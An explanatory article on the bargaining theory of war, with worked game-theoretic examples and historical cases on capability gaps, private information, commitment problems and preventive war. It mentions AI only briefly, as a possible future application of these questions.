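# Bargaining, war and concession when one side is known to be stronger

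## Why would two sides fight if both knew who would win?

In political science, the bargaining theory of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as a strip of land or control of a government, and each can either settle for a share of it or fight for the whole. The theory implies that if both can see who would win, the weaker side should give way, and the stronger side should get roughly what it could have won by fighting. Biologists ask a similar question about animals, which often break off a contest over food or mates before either does the other much harm. Artificial intelligence now also raises the question of whether a country with a clear lead in AI, or an AI system stronger than the people around it, would get its way without a fight.

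A capability gap is a difference between two sides in their power to win a fight. The gap is legible if the other side can estimate it correctly before fighting starts. A side makes a concession when it gives up something of value under threat, without fighting for it. It capitulates when it concedes everything the stronger side demands, including control of its own territory or government.

Wars keep happening between governments that know how destructive war is. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, took this as what a theory of war has to explain. War destroys lives and property whoever wins, so both sides would have done better to sign the eventual settlement before the fighting began. This is true even of a war that the winner thinks was worth it, because the winner could have had the same gains without the losses. A government's expectation that it would gain more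 from a war than it would lose therefore explains little about why it fought. The lack of a world government to stop states from using force makes war possible, but it doesn't explain why they would fight rather than settle.

### The bargaining range

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, and an issue of size 1, which can stand for all the territory between them. A settlement gives A a share x, between 0 and 1, and gives B the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p, B wins otherwise, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A cA and costs B cB, both greater than zero.

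If they fight, A gets 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and it loses cA either way, so it expects p − cA. B expects 1 − p − cB. These are their reservation values, the least that each will accept without fighting. A will take any share x of at least p − cA. B will take any deal that leaves it at least 1 − p − cB, so it will let A have up to p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − cA and p + cB to war. This is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the total that the two would lose by fighting.

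In Fearon's own example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player, so neither should accept less than that. But any split that gives each player more than $30, such as $31 and $69, leaves both better off than fighting.

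If one player would instead win nine times in ten, war is worth $90 − $20 = $70 to the stronger player and $10 − $20 = −$10 to the weaker. The stronger player will not settle for less than $70, and the weaker would rather accept nothing than fight. Many deals are still possible, but they are much worse for the weaker player than when the two were equally strong.

### What a known gap changes

The bargaining range doesn't determine where within it the two sides will settle. Fearon gets a definite answer by adding a rule that A makes a final offer, which B can only accept or go to war. If A knows B's reservation value, its best move is to demand p + cB, the most B will concede without going to war. The table gives the results when war costs each side 0.05.

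| A's chance of winning (p) | Bargaining range (A's share) | A's demand | What B keeps | What B expects from war | Most that B could keep in any deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 to 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.06 |

In the bottom row the formula gives a demand of 1.04, but A cannot take more than everything, so the demand stops at 1. B capitulates because fighting would leave it worse off. B concedes more as p rises, but the chance of war is zero in every row. In this model, a large capability gap that both sides can see changes only the terms of the settlement. It does not make peace more likely than an even match does, since two sides who know they are equal also settle.

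The last column shows the most that B, the weaker side, can get in a deal. A will never accept less than p − cA, so B can never keep more than (1 − p) + cA, which is B's chance of winning plus A's cost of fighting. At p = 0.99, nearly all of that comes from A's cost, so a very weak side gets something mainly because the stronger side wants to avoid the cost of fighting it.

To keep that much, B would have to make the final offer. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyzes such a game, in which war destroys a fraction d of the territory instead of imposing separate costs. Suppose A would win with probability 0.99 and d is 0.1. War is worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 to A, so B offers that and keeps 0.109. If B fought, it would expect 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. B therefore gains 0.1 by settling, which is all that the war would have destroyed. The result holds generally when everything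 is known, so a side that faces a dissatisfied opponent would rather concede enough to satisfy it than fight, however much it has to hand over.

Powell does not think this supports the model. As he reads the record, the more certain British leaders became in 1939 of what Hitler wanted, the less willing they were to grant it. The basic model cannot explain that, so Powell drops its assumption that both sides will keep to a deal.

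How much B gives up also depends on what it held before. The demand in the middle row takes 0.45 from B if the two sides began with half each, but nothing if A already held 0.95. Powell calls a state dissatisfied only when it would rather fight than keep what it has, so a state far stronger than its neighbour has no reason to threaten it if the division of territory already reflects its strength.

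Laboratory experiments, where the players' strengths can be known exactly, have tested the prediction of peace at every p. In *An Experimental Analysis of Asymmetric Power in Conflict Bargaining*, Sieberg, Clark and colleagues (2013) had players bargain in several stages, and each player had a given chance of winning if the talks failed. Standard theory predicts that the stronger player will push its demand to the limit and that no one will fight. But demands tracked the odds less closely than predicted, and a significant share of the bargains ended in conflict, whether or not the players were well matched. A model in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more, reproduced the pattern.

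In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) found stronger evidence against the idea that a known gap in strength prevents fighting. When a division came from outside and the players could only accept or reject it, conflict was equally likely at every balance of power. When the players chose their own demands, conflict was more likely the more unequal their power was. This is probably because knowing the odds does not settle who gets the savings from peace. Both players can see the bargaining range, but each demands a division near the end that favors them, and sometimes their demands are incompatible. The stakes in these experiments were far smaller than in a war. Still, some players fought even though they agreed on the odds, as the model assumes and real rivals rarely do.

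### Strength, odds and willingness to fight

The terms cA and cB express each side's cost of war as a fraction of the value of winning. In Fearon's example, a war costs $20 and the prize is $100, so the cost is 0.2. The same war would have a cost of 0.02 if the prize were $1,000 and 0.8 if it were $25. If two states have little to gain from beating each other, their costs in this sense are high even if the war would do little damage.

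A side that everyone knows is stronger may still concede most of a prize if fighting for it would cost too much. Suppose the stronger side would win the $25 prize nine times in ten, but war would cost it 0.8 of the prize's value. War is then worth only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 of the prize to that side, so a weaker opponent who could make the final offer would keep nine tenths.

In the reverse case, the weak side cares enormously about the outcome. Suppose that A's chance of winning, p, is 0.99, but B is fighting for its existence and counts its cost of war, cB, as only 0.005 of what is at stake. The most that A can demand without a war is then 0.995, which leaves B with 0.005. In the model, B gives up everything peacefully only if cB is at least as large as its chance of winning, 1 − p. That condition is easy to meet when B has one chance in a hundred, but a side willing to bear almost any loss may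 not meet it.

Strength, the probability of victory and willingness to fight are separate things, though everyday speech runs them together. Strength is what a side has, such as troops, weapons and money. The probability of victory depends on strength, but also on plans, on what other states will do, and on how long the population will put up with a war. Willingness to fight, which political scientists call resolve, depends on how much harm a war would do relative to what is at stake. If both sides can see how much stronger one of them is, that settles the probability of victory but not either side's resolve.

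### What the model assumes

The model treats each state as a single rational actor. Real leaders can misjudge things, and they can start a war whose burdens fall on soldiers and taxpayers. Fearon thinks such cases matter a great deal in practice, but he sets them aside to find out what could cause a war even without them. He also assumes both sides accept that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is.

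The argument also assumes that neither side loves risk. Disliking risk widens the bargaining range. If two players are dividing $100, and each values an even chance of winning it all the same as $25 for certain, both would prefer any split between $25 and $75 to a fight, even if fighting cost nothing. A leader who loves risk would be like a compulsive gambler, willing to bet the state. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, though Hitler may be an exception.

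The model also assumes that the two sides can divide the issue finely enough to reach a settlement inside the range. This could explain some wars, since a throne or a holy city may be impossible to divide. Fearon accepts the logic of this explanation but doubts that it accounts for much. Most disputes have several parts, and states can trade one against another or pay the difference in cash. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Two sides can also draw lots for something they cannot split, as Mafia bosses have done with construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne. Nobody suggested that the candidates take turns, but that was because of convention and domestic politics, not because a throne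 cannot be shared that way.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisible issues are not a separate explanation for war. A war over something indivisible is already a lottery, and a destructive one. If A would win with probability 0.9, the two sides could draw lots at the same odds instead, and both would be better off because they would avoid the damage of war. Powell is responding to several scholars who give indivisibility a larger role. Hassner argues that people often see sacred places as impossible to share, and Goddard argues that territory comes to look indivisible through the way the parties justify their claims. Powell accepts that such beliefs may make states bargain harder, but he argues that a better deal than war still exists and that the obstacle is getting the loser of the draw to abide by it.

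A known capability gap makes that obstacle easy to see. Suppose A has a 0.99 chance of winning a war, at a cost of 0.05, and loses the draw. A now holds nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.94 to it, so it has a reason to fight.

Two sides that both know who would win may still fight because of a commitment problem, in which a deal they both prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon accepts this as one of two explanations of war between rational states. The other is private information, where one side knows something about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and has a reason to mislead.

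### Blainey's claim

Two decades before Fearon's article, the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. He called war "a dispute about the measurement of power." He compared diplomats to merchants who trade concessions. What each side demands for a concession, and what it will give for one, depend on how strong it thinks it is. If both think themselves strong, their terms are too far apart for a deal. For example, Prussia and France both went to war in 1870 fairly confident of winning. Fighting shows which side was right, and peace follows once the two agree again about their bargaining power.

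Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r. If p and r add up to more than 1, at least one side is too optimistic. The bargaining range shrinks by the excess and disappears once the excess is greater than cA + cB. In the $100 example, if each player is certain of victory, each will hold out for $80, and no split can satisfy both. Much less optimism can also rule out a deal, even if the weaker side expects to lose. Suppose the costs are 0.05 each, A correctly puts its chance of winning at 0.9, and B puts its own at 0.25 when it is really 0.1. The excess is 0.15 and the costs add up to 0.10, so no deal is possible.

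Blainey concluded, against a long tradition, that if agreement about strength keeps the peace, then a clear preponderance of power, with one side much stronger than the other, should be safer than an even balance. His evidence is how long peace lasted after different kinds of war. The indecisive wars of the eighteenth century led to short periods of peace. The War of the Austrian Succession began within five years of the end of the War of the Polish Succession, and the Seven Years War began eight years after the Austrian war ended. The decisive defeat of Napoleon in 1815 opened a long peace.

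The pattern is suggestive, but it depends on which wars count as decisive. Blainey lists the First World War among the most decisive of the last three centuries. Geoffrey Lehmann's *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the 2025 edition of Blainey's book, calls Germany's defeat in that war indecisive and takes the return of war two decades later as support for Blainey. If the same war can be counted as decisive or indecisive, the rule is hard to refute. Blainey himself explains that peace fails because agreement about strength seldom outlasts a generation, as memories fade and new leaders blame the old ones for the defeat.

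Fearon objects that Blainey traces the disagreement largely to national moods and wishful thinking, which may be right but does not show how rational governments could come to disagree. Fearon also objects that war does not require disagreement about strength. A and B can hold the same estimate of p and still go to war if A underrates B's willingness to fight and demands too much. Part of this dispute is about what counts as strength. According to a Hoover Institution review of Blainey's book, his seven ingredients of strength include memories of the last war's suffering, nationalism and leaders' personalities, and much of that belongs under willingness to fight. On either account, the two sides could avoid the war by telling each other the truth, so Fearon still has to explain why a state with strength or weakness to hide would not speak, or would not be believed.

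## How does private information lead to a fight?

Germany's leaders in July 1914 misjudged how Russia and Britain would respond if Austria attacked Serbia. Fearon points out that ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because Germany's leaders could have asked the two governments what they would do.

Disagreements about strength raise the same problem. Fearon relies on the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that two rational people with the same information should give an uncertain event the same odds. Because war is complicated, two general staffs might study the same facts and still make different forecasts, but then at least one has reasoned imperfectly. Rational governments can differ only if each has private information, such as the quality of its troops, its war plan or what an ally has promised. Each should then distrust its own estimate, since it lacks the other's information,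 and both would gain by pooling what they know.

Fearon argues that the two sides don't simply share their private information because each wants a good deal as well as peace, and the deal depends on what the other side believes. A government may exaggerate its strength or resolve to win concessions. It may also hide its strength to protect a plan of attack, or hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. These incentives to misrepresent make even honest statements hard to believe.

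On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Jagow, told his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but Berlin expected Russia to give it even if it was bluffing. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how strongly Germany backed Austria's plans, and he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do because the question might have revealed this. Fearon suggests that this is why the British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

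### A safe demand and a risky one

Suppose a challenger, A, can make a final demand of a target, B. A would beat a weak B with probability 0.9 and a strong B with probability 0.6, and war costs each side 0.1. Both sides know that A is the favorite either way, but only B knows whether it is weak or strong, and therefore how large the capability gap is.

A strong B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from war, so it will accept a demand of up to 0.7. A weak B expects 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so it will accept even a demand of 1.0. A needs to consider only these two demands, because anything between them would still lead a strong B to fight and would get less from a weak one.

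The safe demand always gives A 0.7. The risky demand gives A everything if B is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A if B is strong. If h is the chance that B is weak, the risky demand is worth h + 0.5(1 − h) = 0.5 + 0.5h on average, which is more than 0.7 when h is greater than 0.4.

| Chance that B is weak | Value of demanding 0.7 | Value of demanding 1.0 | A's better demand | Chance of war |
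|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

A knows that the risky demand may start a war, but makes it because the likely gain is worth the risk. War is most likely when h is just above 0.4, where A is barely confident enough to make that demand. The chance of war is then almost 60 percent.

If A knew B's type, it would demand 1.0 from a weak B and 0.7 from a strong one, and neither would fight. When the two types are equally likely, A would then get 0.85 on average instead of 0.75. But A can't learn B's type by asking. If A lowered its demand whenever B claimed to be strong, a weak B would make the claim too and keep 0.3 instead of nothing. Fearon proves more generally that if making an announcement does not itself reduce B's payoff, A will make the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war will be the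 same as if B had said nothing.

This depends on the states bargaining over only one issue. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, models states that bargain over two issues and finds that costless statements can then change what the other side believes, sometimes dramatically. In general, a threat over one issue convinces the target most if the target is thought to care a great deal about that issue and not to be irresolute about the other.

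### Would another way of bargaining help?

In the example, A can make a final demand, and B can only accept it or fight. A different bargaining procedure might prevent some of these wars. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal models, shows that whether it would depends on what information is private.

If both sides agree on the odds and only their costs of war are private, a mediator can propose dividing the territory in proportion to each side's chance of winning. Each side then gets the share it would expect to win by fighting, without the cost, so it prefers the division to war whatever its private cost. Baliga and Sjöström credit this result to the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay. A challenger who can make a final demand may still prefer to risk war by demanding more.

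When strength is private, the two sides don't agree on the proportions. In the example, any procedure that always ends in peace must leave B with at least 0.3, because a strong B would fight rather than take less, and a weak B can copy whatever a strong one does. That leaves A with at most 0.7. But A could also attack without bargaining, which is worth 0.8 against a weak B and 0.5 against a strong one. If h is the probability that B is weak, attacking is worth 0.5 + 0.3h on average. This is more than 0.7 when h is above two thirds, so no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace in that case.

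Baliga and Sjöström trace the general theorem to Bester and Wärneryd and to Fey and Ramsay. It holds only if the losses from fighting are small enough relative to the uncertainty about strength. In the example, if the two sides' losses from fighting added up to 0.3 instead of 0.2, a peaceful procedure would exist at every value of h.

A better procedure can still make war much rarer. Suppose h is 0.8, so that A's risky demand would lead to war one time in five. A mediator could instead offer B 0.24 for certain if it admits to being weak. If B claims to be strong, it has an 80 percent chance of getting 0.3 and a 20 percent chance of war. A weak B gains nothing by lying, since war is worth nothing to it and 80 percent of 0.3 is 0.24. A strong B accepts the risk because war is also worth 0.3 to it. War then happens only when B is strong and the talks fail, which is 4 percent of the time. By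 Baliga and Sjöström's formula, no procedure can do better. Some risk of war has to remain, because without it a weak B would claim to be strong.

Rivals who know they are equal can settle, as in the basic model, but two sides that agree one of them is much stronger may be unable to avoid war if they disagree about how much stronger. These results do not support the idea that evenly matched rivals are in the most danger. For a capability gap to keep the peace, the weaker side has to know roughly how large the gap is, as well as who has the advantage.

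### Can both sides rationally be too optimistic?

Blainey thought that many wars begin because both sides expect to do well. Fey and Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that this cannot explain a war between rational states. They assume that war happens only if both sides choose it. A government that finds its opponent ready to fight should therefore consider what the opponent knows and lower its own estimate of how well it will do. Once both sides have done this, they cannot both still think that fighting is the better choice.

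Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, that the result comes from assuming either side can secure a peaceful outcome on its own. In the standard bargaining model, a state can avoid war only on terms the other side will accept, and they argued that mutual optimism can cause war in that model.

One of Baliga and Sjöström's models shows how much depends on this assumption. Each side holds half of the territory and has a secret strength between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose equally strong sides have even chances, the strongest possible side would beat the weakest nine times in ten, and war destroys value for each side equal to 5 percent of the whole territory. Either side can start a war alone. Each will then attack if its strength is above 0.25, and war breaks out about 94 percent of the time. Even a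 fairly weak side attacks because its choice matters only when the other side does not attack, and a side that does not attack is probably even weaker.

A side with a strength between 0.25 and 0.75 would no longer want war if it learned that its opponent also wanted war. It cannot safely tell its opponent this, because a plea for peace would reveal weakness and make the opponent more eager to attack.

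Suppose instead that war requires both sides to choose it. The weakest side still willing to fight would face only opponents at least as strong as itself. It would have at best an even chance of winning and would have to pay for the war, so it would rather keep its half. The same reasoning then applies to the next weakest, and so on until nobody fights.

The dispute is therefore about whether one side can stop a war without giving anything up. An attacker doesn't need its victim's consent, and a victim that refuses to fight has to take the attacker's terms, which may be much worse than what it held before. Slantchev and Tarar's assumption seems to fit most crises better, although Fey and Ramsay are right that a rational government should learn from its opponent's willingness to fight.

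### Signals that cost something

To be believed, a strong government has to do something a weaker one would not want to copy. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad and making public threats that would be politically damaging to abandon.

A signal may not be convincing just because it is costly. In the safe and risky demand example, a weak B gains 0.3 if A believes that it is strong. A strong B gains nothing from being believed, because it gets 0.3 whether it settles or fights. If both types could make the same costly display, the weak type would therefore have more reason to make it. Running a risk of war separates the types better, because war is worth 0.3 to a strong B and nothing to a weak one. The most convincing signals are therefore dangerous. A mobilization that stakes a leader's reputation may persuade the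 other side, but it also makes backing down harder for the leader. Fearon concludes that costly signals do not in general remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may even increase it.

### When the stronger side hides its strength

A side that is stronger than its opponent believes may have good reasons not to correct the mistake. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own largely untested army had improved.

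According to Fearon, most historians who have studied the Russo-Japanese War closely think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had done the same. Russia made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria because its leaders believed that Japan would not dare to fight. Japan could not convince them by saying that its army was good, since it would have said so even if the army were weak. It also could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

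China faced a similar choice in the autumn of 1950, as American-led United Nations forces advanced through North Korea. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, asks why China moved more than 300,000 troops into the country in secret if it wanted to deter the advance. In late November, the American command thought it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers," against its own 440,000 troops, and launched an offensive to end the war by Christmas. A mass Chinese counterattack shattered the offensive. A visible Chinese army might have stopped the advance without a battle, but American aircraft could also have attacked it before it was ready.

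In Slantchev's model, a challenger that may be weak or strong makes a demand. The opponent either accepts it or goes to war, and can pay to mobilize more forces before fighting. Mobilizing is worth the cost only against a strong challenger. A strong challenger therefore wants to look strong while bargaining, so that the opponent accepts its demand, but weak if the opponent chooses war, so that the opponent doesn't mobilize.

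Suppose a strong challenger would win a war with probability 0.9 if its opponent has not mobilized and 0.7 if it has. For a weak challenger, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.15. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.05, mobilizing lowers the opponent's by 0.1, and the two types are equally likely. In one equilibrium (a pattern of behavior in which neither side can gain by changing only its own part), the weak challenger always makes a small demand, while the strong challenger makes a large demand half the time and the same small demand otherwise.

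| For a strong challenger | Large demand | Small demand |
|---|---|---|
| Share demanded | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Chance that the opponent fights | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| Opponent mobilizes first | Yes | No |
| Value of war to the challenger | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Value of making the demand | About 0.67 | About 0.67 |

The large demand shows that the challenger is strong, because a weak one would not risk a war it would probably lose. But it also gives the opponent reason to prepare. After a small demand, the opponent puts the chance that the challenger is strong at only one in three, too low to justify mobilizing. By making the small demand, the strong challenger gives up a better settlement for the chance to fight an unprepared opponent.

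Slantchev finds that a larger advantage from surprise makes this deception less common, because an opponent with more to lose by being unprepared will mobilize on weaker suspicion. He also argues that open political debate may put democracies at a disadvantage, because it reveals their resolve to an enemy who can then prepare.

The model has other equilibria, including one in which strong challengers never pretend to be weak, so feigning weakness is only one of the strategies that can be rational. Historians also disagree about China's aims. If its leaders wanted to fight in any case, as some argue, Slantchev's model isn't needed to explain their secrecy. But his argument weakens an inference that American officials relied on in 1950, that a government that takes no costly action must lack the strength or the will to fight.

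Some military advantages work only while the enemy doesn't know about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American methods for tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States kept its success secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States took years to recover some of the ability it lost. While such an advantage stays hidden, it can help win a war, but it gives the other side no reason to concede.

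In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that a state in a long peacetime competition is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could replace it with something similar once the enemy learned to defeat it, or if the enemy might not find a countermeasure at all. Their earlier essay illustrates both conditions. In 1983 the United States released intercepted Soviet air defense communications to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and Soviet air defense was likely to resist an expensive overhaul. But the United States reportedly kept quiet about a program to disrupt Soviet military command systems, which the Soviets could have countered fairly easily.

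A state can sometimes show what a weapon does without showing how it works. In the 1980s, according to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft were real while feeding them false technical details. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, also favors such partial disclosure and adds that forces that cannot practice with a secret weapon may use it badly.

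Holmes also recalls that visible strength can mislead. Late in the Cold War, Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck and looked formidable, while American ships with better technology kept their missiles inside the hull. An observer judging by appearances could have picked the wrong winner.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Before the 2003 invasion, other governments did not believe Iraq's denials that it had banned weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived United Nations inspectors in the 1990s. The inspectors left in 1998 and did not return until November 2002. The following month, Iraq declared that it had no banned weapons. Iraq would have said the same if it still had them, and Washington rejected the declaration. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and found no stockpiles.

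A common explanation is that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to remain unsure about Iraq's weapons. The Survey Group's 2004 report described Iran as a major influence on his weapons policy. In FBI interviews that year, Saddam said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors. Evidence that reassured Washington would also have reached Tehran. Baliga and Sjöström argue that a government might refuse inspections even when they could establish the truth, because doubt may deter its enemies without provoking states that only want security.

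The Iraqi evidence does not settle whether Saddam planned the ambiguity, because he made his statements in captivity, after the policy had failed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Iraq was not trying to bluff. Its leaders feared that admitting past deception would bring more punishment rather than sanctions relief, and they struggled to make their own officials cooperate fully with inspectors. If she is right, Iraq failed to prove its innocence because of its record of cheating and the disorder within its government, and Iran mattered much less.

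On either account, the case differs from the gamble in the worked example. The overall gap in capability was clear, since nobody seriously doubted that the United States could defeat Iraq's army. The uncertainty was about particular weapons and what Iraq might later do with them. Even a convincing inspection in 2003 could have shown only what Iraq had at the time, and could not have bound it to stay disarmed after the inspectors left and sanctions ended.

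## Why would a side refuse a deal that is better than war?

A side that expects the other to break a deal may refuse it even when both know who would win a war. Saddam Hussein had reason to doubt any settlement in 2003. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that Washington undercut its threats by refusing to promise that Saddam could stay in power if he disarmed.

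### When power is about to shift

Suppose A and B have one unit to divide in each of two periods. A is stronger now but declining. It would win a war today with probability 0.7, but a war in the second period with probability only 0.2. A war today settles both periods and costs each side 0.2, while a war in the second period costs each side 0.1. Both sides know all this.

War today is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to A and 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 to B. To avoid it, B can hand over at most the whole unit in the first period. In the second period A expects only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting, so if B makes the final demand, it will leave A only 0.1. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to A, which is less than the 1.2 it expects from war, so A attacks. Political scientists call this a preventive war, a war that a side starts now because it expects to be weaker later.

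B would willingly promise more. If it could bind itself to leave A 0.3 in the second period, A would get 1.3 over the two periods and B would get 0.7, and both would be better off than in a war. But A knows in advance that once the second period arrives, B can demand 0.9 and A will accept. If A's later chance of winning were 0.4, A would expect 0.3 from a war in the second period, so peace would be worth up to 1.3 to A and would hold.

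The outcome also depends on who makes the last demand. B expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war in the second period, so A could keep 0.3 if it made the final demand itself, and it would then have no need to attack. Powell identifies shifts so large that war follows however the two sides bargain. Let V be the value of everything there is to divide, now and later. Let WA and WB be what each side can secure by fighting now, and let WB′ be what B can secure by fighting in the next period. Finally, let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that both sides give to the next period compared with this one. War follows if

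δWB′ − WB > V − (WA + WB).

The left side is the growth in what B can get by force, and the right side is what war would destroy. In the example, with δ set at 1, what B can get by force grows by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, while war would destroy 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. The condition does not hold, so a different way of bargaining could prevent war. The condition holds in the last two rows of the table.

| A's chance of winning now | A's chance later | Value of war now to A | Most A gets from peace if B makes the last demand | Most A gets from peace if A makes it | Result |
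|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Peace |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | War only if B makes the last demand |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.15 | War |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | War |

Powell also gives a version in which the two sides bargain indefinitely and war permanently destroys a fraction d of what they are dividing. If both care enough about the future, war is certain when B's chance of winning will rise in one round by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a tenth, the threshold is about 11 percentage points. A rise of 50 points in one round would therefore cause a war, but the same rise spread evenly over ten rounds would not make war certain, because each step would be only 5 points.

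A attacks only because B cannot give A enough in advance. If B owned something else worth 0.2 and could hand it over today, peace would be worth 1.3 to A. The two sides could also bargain over the shift in power. B might agree, for example, to arm more slowly, so that A's later chance of winning is 0.4. *Bargaining over power* adds this possibility to the standard model and finds that war then never occurs, although it can still occur when the model is extended. But if B could quickly lift the limit on its arms, A would have the same fear as before. Limits on growing AI capabilities would raise the same difficulty.

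Laboratory experiments support the basic argument. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, separated the effects of private information and the commitment problem, and found that the commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. When power was going to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. Private information could still cause conflict in other settings, because this comparison covered only games in which players already had a reason to fight early. In experiments by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), high costs of fighting almost eliminated preventive wars when the rising side's first offer was large enough. That fits the theory, in which the two sides save more by avoiding a costly war, and the rising side has to make its concessions early.

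### Other reasons to fight a weaker opponent

Powell describes another reason for war, which does not require a shift in power. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a state that eliminates the enemy can stop paying. Suppose a state holds half of the territory, worth 0.5 a year, but spends 0.1 a year on deterrence. It would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would permanently destroy a fifth of the territory's value. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year, which is less than 0.5 but more than the 0.4 the state has left after paying for deterrence. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting the war at the best moment.

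A government may also fight because peace would weaken it at home. Suppose whichever faction is in power keeps 80 percent of what the country holds and gives a rival faction the rest. The current ruling faction has a 50 percent chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 90 percent chance if the country fights and wins. The country would win with a probability of 90 percent, and war destroys a tenth of the prize. War is therefore worth 81 percent of the prize to the country on average, and the country should accept any offer above that. But the ruling faction expects to get about 60 percent of the prize from war and only half of whatever a peaceful deal brings, so it would fight even if the enemy offered the whole prize.

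The rival faction cannot prevent this by promising to share more generously after taking power, because its promise would not be credible. In Powell's model, the problem is more likely to cause war when the country has a better chance of winning, so a large capability gap can make it worse.

### The advantage of striking first

If attacking first helps enough, waiting can shift the balance of power. Suppose A would win with probability 0.9 if it attacked first and 0.7 if B did, so both sides know A is much stronger either way. War destroys a tenth of a prize worth 1. A expects 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from attacking first, and B expects 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. These add up to 1.08, which is more than the whole prize, so no division can give each side as much as it expects from attacking first.

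There is still a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. If A attacks, B expects only 0.09, so both would prefer a division that gave A 0.85 and B 0.15. But B could then do better by breaking the agreement and attacking first. In Powell's analysis this happens whenever the difference between striking first and being struck exceeds d/(1 − d), which is the same 11 points as before, and here the difference is 20 points.

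### Concessions that make the other side stronger

Territory, unlike money, may help its owner win the next war. The Golan Heights were valuable to both sides in 1967 partly for this reason. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, finds that the fear that one concession would invite another mostly does not lead states to fight over such territory, although it seems natural to expect that it would.

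In Fearon's model, one state proposes a division of territory in each round, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each side's odds of winning a war depend on how much territory it held in the previous round. He proves that if power changes smoothly with territory, war never happens, even though neither side can promise to stop making demands. The state making demands can always find one small enough that its opponent would rather accept than fight.

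The weaker state may still cease to exist. Suppose A makes the demands and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. In each round A takes an extra slice of c(1 − δ)², where c is B's cost of war and δ is higher the more B cares about the future. If c equals the value of all the territory for one round and δ is 0.9, the slice is 1 percent, and A takes everything in 50 rounds from an equal division. Doubling c doubles the slice. If δ is 0.95 instead, the slice falls to a quarter of 1 percent and A needs 200 rounds.

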